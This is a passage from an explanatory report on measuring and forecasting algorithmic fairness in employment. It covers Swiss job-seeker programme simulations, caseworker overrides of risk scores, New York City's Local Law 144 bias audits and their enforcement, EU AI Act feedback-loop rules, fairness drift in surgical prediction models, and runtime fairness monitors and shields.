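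Suppose that, among people at 60% risk of long-term unemployment, half are highly motivated and have a 50% risk, while the others have a 70% risk. The records don't include motivation. If caseworkers send only the motivated half on a course that has no effect, 50% of participants and 70% of the others become long-term unemployed. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the course lowers risk by 20 points. In the small example, the analyst would then forecast a gap of 2 points, but the true gap would stay at 6.

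Zezulka and Genin had unusually good data for dealing with this problem, including caseworkers' ratings of their clients' employability. They also cite evidence that Swiss caseworkers assigned programmes almost as if at random, which makes participants and non-participants more comparable. Still, 79% of people on computer courses were Swiss citizens, compared with 63% of people in no programme, so assignment was not entirely random. Adjusting for citizenship is easy, but a similar difference in motivation might go unnoticed.

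The estimated effects are also less certain than the published figures suggest. Fewer than 900 people in the sample had vocational training, so chance alone gives their unemployment rate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, yet the published standard errors for the programme effects are all below 0.1. Comparisons between policies are more reliable because every policy is evaluated with the same estimated effects. But the difference between a gap of 3.9 points and one of 4.1 is too small to show that equal opportunity would widen the gap.

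### More places, different effects

The most promising forecast, a gap of 0.9 points, depends on increasing the number of programme places fivefold. Vocational, computer and language courses together served about 5% of the people in the simulation. Five times as many places would serve about 25%, and the courses might work less well with more participants and newly hired teachers.

Training can also help participants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other job seekers. Suppose that in the small example this is true of every job a trained person gets, and that women and men miss out on these jobs equally often. Training 30 women and 10 men at high risk would then leave 39 women and 37 men long-term unemployed. The gap would still fall to 2 points, but the total would stay at 76. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that such displacement would violate their assumption of stable effects.

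They also concede that the assumption of no feedback is strictly false, because some people find work and later become unemployed again with a different work history. They hope the effect is small, since far more people are employed than unemployed. This may be reasonable for a forecast of a year or two, but their method can't show whether small changes build up over many rounds.

### Causal graphs for repeated decisions

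*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed causal graphs as a common language for models of long-term fairness. Each variable in such a model has its own equation. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst replaces only the equation for decisions and recalculates everything that depends on it. To cover many rounds, the analyst adds an equation that turns this round's decision and outcome into next round's characteristics, a feedback that Zezulka and Genin leave out.

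Creager and colleagues applied the method to the lending model by Liu and colleagues. In one test, a bank used data from a profit-maximising policy to predict the results of other thresholds. It had made few loans to people with low scores, so a simple regression predicted poorly for policies that would lend to them. A doubly robust estimate was more accurate for both groups. Creager and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could check the estimates against the true answer, which is impossible with the Swiss records.

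The method still needs some variation in past decisions, because lenders don't learn how rejected applicants would have repaid. For the same reason, Zezulka and Genin assume that there are no unprecedented decisions.

Creager and colleagues also simulated several rounds of lending under equal opportunity, using repayment probabilities that wrongly ignored differences between groups at the same score. The error changed the bank's profit little but affected the groups' credit scores more. As in the simulation by Rateike and colleagues, a lender who tracked only profit would see little sign of the mistake.

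Creager and colleagues can follow a population over time but have to assume how it changes, whereas Zezulka and Genin estimate effects from real records but cover only one round. A multi-round forecast for job seekers would also need data on how support affects their later spells of unemployment.

### Caseworkers who depart from the score

Any forecast also needs an accurate estimate of who will get support under the new policy. Caseworkers usually make the final decision, so the official rules may be a poor guide. Zezulka and Genin describe their best-programme and random-programme assignments as upper and lower bounds on what caseworkers might achieve. But these bounds cover only the choice of programme, because in both the office follows the priority list exactly.

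Swiss caseworkers have not always followed the recommendations of such tools. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* describes a randomised trial of software that recommended programmes for job seekers. Only 12% of job seekers got the programme the software recommended most highly, whether or not their caseworker saw the recommendations.

In a later trial, reported in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg saw the predicted length of unemployment for a random half of their cases. The trial covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers in 2013 and 2014. The policy aimed to direct support to people at risk of long-term unemployment, but the predictions led caseworkers to hold more early follow-up meetings with people whose predicted unemployment was short, and those people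 found work sooner.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If the model predicts that someone will find a job quickly and they don't, a supervisor may suspect that the caseworker did too little. In the comparison group, caseworkers did not favour people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which supports this explanation over a general preference for easy cases. The model explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, so caseworkers might respond differently to a more accurate one.

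A forecast based on the official aim would have wrongly predicted who got the extra attention. In Zezulka and Genin's data, women had higher average risk scores, so a similar response there would tend to favour men. But programme assignments in Fribourg hardly changed, so the trial doesn't show that caseworkers would reverse a priority list for training.

Rambjer studied a system in regular use at Sweden's employment service, covering 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The booking system assigned job seekers to caseworkers almost at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who departed from the algorithm often with those who did so less. Rambjer estimated that if caseworkers had followed the algorithm while leaving the same number of people to search for work alone, the employment rate among people searching alone would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. By this measure,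 caseworkers were worse than the algorithm at reserving programmes for the people who needed them most. Overall employment was also lower among job seekers whose caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often.

The Swedish algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects of finding work justified. Caseworkers reduced this disparity in access by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Immigrants' employment did not change, but the correction reduced employment among the Swedish-born, the group it was supposed to help. The study compares caseworkers' decisions with the algorithm's, so it doesn't show whether introducing the system reduced long-term unemployment.

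An office can check its forecast only if it records what happens to people. Galdón-Clavell found that the employment agency in Barcelona doesn't systematically collect outcomes after it sends a shortlist to an employer. The agency could compare men's and women's shortlisting rates, but it could not estimate how its decisions affect their employment.

Following a score strictly can also make later evaluation harder. If everyone at high risk gets training, the new records contain no similar untrained people to compare them with. Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend building some randomisation into such policies. In the small example, 60 people at the highest risk compete for 40 places, so the office could assign the places by lottery and still fill them all. Sixty people would be too few to measure a 20-point effect reliably, but about 100 with training and 100 without would usually be enough.

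## New York City's hiring-tool audits and longer monitoring

Zezulka and Genin's forecasts needed outcome records for tens of thousands of job seekers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

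### Computing an impact ratio

The law applies if a tool's score, ranking or recommendation is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. The city's rule, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), defines two figures:

selection rate = people in a group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied

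impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward. The selection rates are 48.0% and 47.0%, so women's impact ratio is 47.0/48.0, or 0.98. Auditors make the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. If every group has a ratio of 1, the tool satisfies demographic parity.

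Employers often compare these ratios with 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

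Impact ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the rule's example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must include the reason for the omission and each omitted group's number of applicants and selection rate.

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The median may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, but the top 20 consists of 16 men and 4 women. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

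Auditors may also combine data from several employers and different jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 30 men and 10 women for one, and 10 men and 30 women for the other. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.33 in each job, but 1 when the jobs are combined. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

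### People the ratio leaves out

The selection rate counts only people who applied, so it can improve because people the tool treats badly give up. Suppose 1,000 men apply to a company every year and its tool selects 400 of them. In the first year 1,000 women apply, of whom 400 have had a career break. The tool selects 40% of women without a break but only 10% of women with one. After a year of rejections, most women with career breaks stop applying, and by the third year all of them have:

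| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with career breaks: applied | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Women with career breaks: selected | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Other women: applied | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Other women: selected | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Women's selection rate | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Women's share of people selected | 41.2% | 38.5% | 37.5% |

Although the tool doesn't change, its impact ratio rises from well below four fifths to exact parity, while the number of women it selects falls from 280 to 240.

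The ratio can also fall when a company does something useful, such as advertising more widely, so an employer that cares only about the ratio can be better off not doing it. Suppose a company selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It then advertises more widely and attracts another 500 women, most of them with less experience, and selects 50 of them. The company now selects 450 women instead of 400, but their selection rate drops from 40% to 30%, and the ratio of their rate to the men's drops from 1 to 0.75.

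The law doesn't cover decisions about who hears of a job. According to the city's guide, it excludes tools that search a bank of CVs, contact potential candidates or invite applications, because the people being considered have not yet applied for a specific position. Suppose an automated system shows an advertisement to 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and 5% of each group apply. If the hiring tool then selects 20% of the applicants from each group, its impact ratio is 1, but the company has selected 80 men and 20 women.

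Past selections also affect who is in the applicant pool. As in Coate and Loury's model, people who expect rejection may not train for the job. The audit's data, like police records, come from the system itself, because the rule requires "historical data" from the tool's own use when there are enough. The data therefore reflect any effect the tool has already had on the pool.

### Few published audits

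For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no automated tool, or may have decided that human judgement outweighs the tool's score. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how each describes its procedures. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

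Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from companies with good results.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

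In the smaller set of audits from the student study, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit that covers every category contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

Missing data make many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women. Another 60 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.89. If all 60 were women whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 40/160, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.56. Using this worst case for each group, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more plausible assumption that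 the unknown applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. Some of these auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits contain no information about how the tool treats people.

### The Comptroller's review and changes by late 2026

The city left enforcement to its consumer protection department. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received few.

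In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings:

- The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.
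- When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review shows only that the department missed faults in published audits. It does not estimate how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a department that waits for complaints and loses most of them would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Timko and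 Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells hiring-tool audits and so benefits if companies expect stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although much of the department's new work concerns prices and subscriptions. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

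Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still contain the same figures. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe requirements for August 2026 that are much the same as those of 2023. They also report that Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices to applicants instead of audits. Courts there may still consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias.

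### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats recruitment systems as high-risk. Unlike New York's law, it covers systems that target job advertisements. Several of its provisions concern systems already in use.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. The tool in the career-break example would probably fall outside this provision because it does not learn after release, even though its applicants change.

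Article 72, on post-market monitoring, could cover that tool. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Employers that use the system must also monitor its operation. But the Act doesn't name a fairness statistic or require providers to count people who have stopped applying, so a provider could monitor accuracy among current applicants for years without noticing the women who left. New York's law specifies which figure to calculate but covers less of the process than the Act, which largely leaves the choice of figures to providers.

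The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Even the earlier date would have left little time to learn how well the provisions work.

### Fairness drift in veterans' hospitals

Repeated measurements can show that an initially fair system has become less fair. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, called such changes "fairness drift" and looked for them in models that predict complications after surgery.

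Researchers used records of about 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. With data from 2013, they trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 and compared their performance by race and sex. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated another to maintain its performance across all patients.

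The gaps between groups changed over time in both versions. Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps. Updates closed some of the gaps that had drifted and widened others. A hospital that updated its model and checked only overall accuracy could therefore make the model less fair without noticing.

These models made predictions about past patients, so they can't have influenced anyone's treatment. The drift must have had other causes, such as changes in the patients, surgical practice or record-keeping. The study is good evidence that fairness can change over ten years, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

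New data may help when outside changes have made a model outdated, but if the model itself caused people to leave, retraining it on those who remain can make matters worse, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of text prediction.

Repeated measurements of one system can't separate the tool's effect from outside drift, but a comparison can. Suppose a company introduces a hiring tool in half its offices, chosen at random. Applications from women fall by 30% in those offices and by 5% in the others. The 5% is outside drift, and the tool probably caused the rest. This works only if rejected applicants don't apply to the company's other offices.

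### Monitoring decisions as they happen

A yearly audit may detect a change late. Runtime monitoring instead updates a fairness measure after every decision. *Algorithmic Fairness* models the decisions as a series of coin tosses, where heads might mean that the next job offer goes to a woman. The chance of heads can change from toss to toss and can depend on everything that happened before.

A monitor could track the share of all offers so far that went to women, or the current probability that an offer goes to a woman. It can calculate the share exactly, but the share changes slowly. If women received 5,000 of the first 10,000 offers and only 40% of the next 1,000, their overall share would still be about 49%. The current probability would reveal the change sooner, but the monitor has to estimate it from the offers.

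Such a monitor reports a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes a range that is probably right at any given moment from one that is probably right the whole time. Frequent checks require the second, stricter kind because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 40% of women, and 100 of each apply every year. By chance alone, the lower group's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about one year out of five. The chance of this happening at least once in five years is about two thirds.

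No monitor can guarantee a forecast of long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system changes. The proof uses a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss and always lands heads afterwards. A run of tails, however long, doesn't show whether the switch is still to come. Such a forecast becomes possible if, for example, the bias never changes or the system follows a Markov chain, like the credit scores in the work by Rateike and colleagues.

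### Overriding decisions

Runtime enforcement goes further and changes decisions to keep the measure within a target range. A simple enforcer, often called a shield, reverses a decision only when it would take the average out of range. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler version that reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from the target.

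One of their examples is a website that should show advertisements from two companies equally often. Suppose the shield reverses a decision in favour of the leading company with probability

3 × (average − 0.5)²

where the average is that company's share of advertisements so far. At 60%, the shield reverses 3% of those decisions, and at 80% it reverses 27%. If the website would otherwise give the company 70% of the places, its share settles at about 65%, with the shield reversing about 5% of all decisions. A steeper formula could bring the share down to 60%, but the shield would then have to reverse 10%.

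Cano and colleagues proved that, with a suitable formula, the average probably stays within a tolerated range after an initial period and eventually settles within a narrower one. Their guarantees are weaker if the website's behaviour changes, for instance because its owners retrain it.

A shield is harder to justify in hiring. It might reject a candidate only because earlier candidates from the same group had done well, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. It also controls only decisions, so it does nothing to bring back applicants who have left the pool. In the career-break example, a shield that equalised selection rates would intervene in the first year but have nothing to correct in the third, even if the women had left by then.

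### Questions that monitoring can't answer

Suppose the company in that example had monitored applications and noticed that the number of women applying fell from 1,000 to 600. It still couldn't tell why from its three years of records. Women with career breaks may have stopped applying because of the tool, or a nearby employer may have started to recruit them.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for a new tool that ignores career breaks. If rejection drove the women away, many might return once they heard about the change, but few would if they had found better jobs elsewhere. To choose between these forecasts, the company needs a model of why people apply, and evidence to test it. The company could survey former applicants or try the new tool in some offices.

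The same problem limited the study of Barcelona's employment agency, whose records didn't show why the gap in shortlisting rates narrowed. More frequent measurements would have shown when the gap narrowed, which might have suggested a cause, but they could not have shown what would have happened under a different selection rule.

### The case for simple audits

A narrow audit has advantages despite what it leaves out. An impact ratio is easy to calculate because an employer needs only its decisions and each applicant's group, while a forecast of long-run disparity may need years of outcomes and a team of statisticians. A law requiring such forecasts from every employer would probably produce many poor ones.

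A standard formula also lets outsiders compare employers and check the work. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse audits by 11 different auditors because they all had to report the same figures. The Comptroller's staff could check the department's reviews for the same reason.

Another advantage is that an employer can't easily dispute the result. If a tool selected 50% of men and 25% of women, that is a fact, whatever the reason. A forecast depends on assumptions that an employer can challenge. In the lending simulations, a small change in how scores responded to repayment could reverse the ranking of two policies. An employer with a bad ratio could use a similar model to claim that the gap will close by itself.

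Today's disparity also matters, even if it won't last, because people whom a biased tool rejects miss out on jobs. An audit that detects the bias is useful to them even if it can't show what will happen over the next decade.

New York's audits are less comparable than they should be. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to compare.

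Comparisons over time are even harder. The researchers could find 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

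Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of every audit, with version numbers and the dates of the data. This would turn separate audits into a time series with little extra work. The rule already requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each group. In the career-break example, the archive would therefore show women's applications falling from 1,000 to 700 in the second year while their impact ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.89. A regulator who saw both changes would have good reason to ask former applicants why they had stopped applying.
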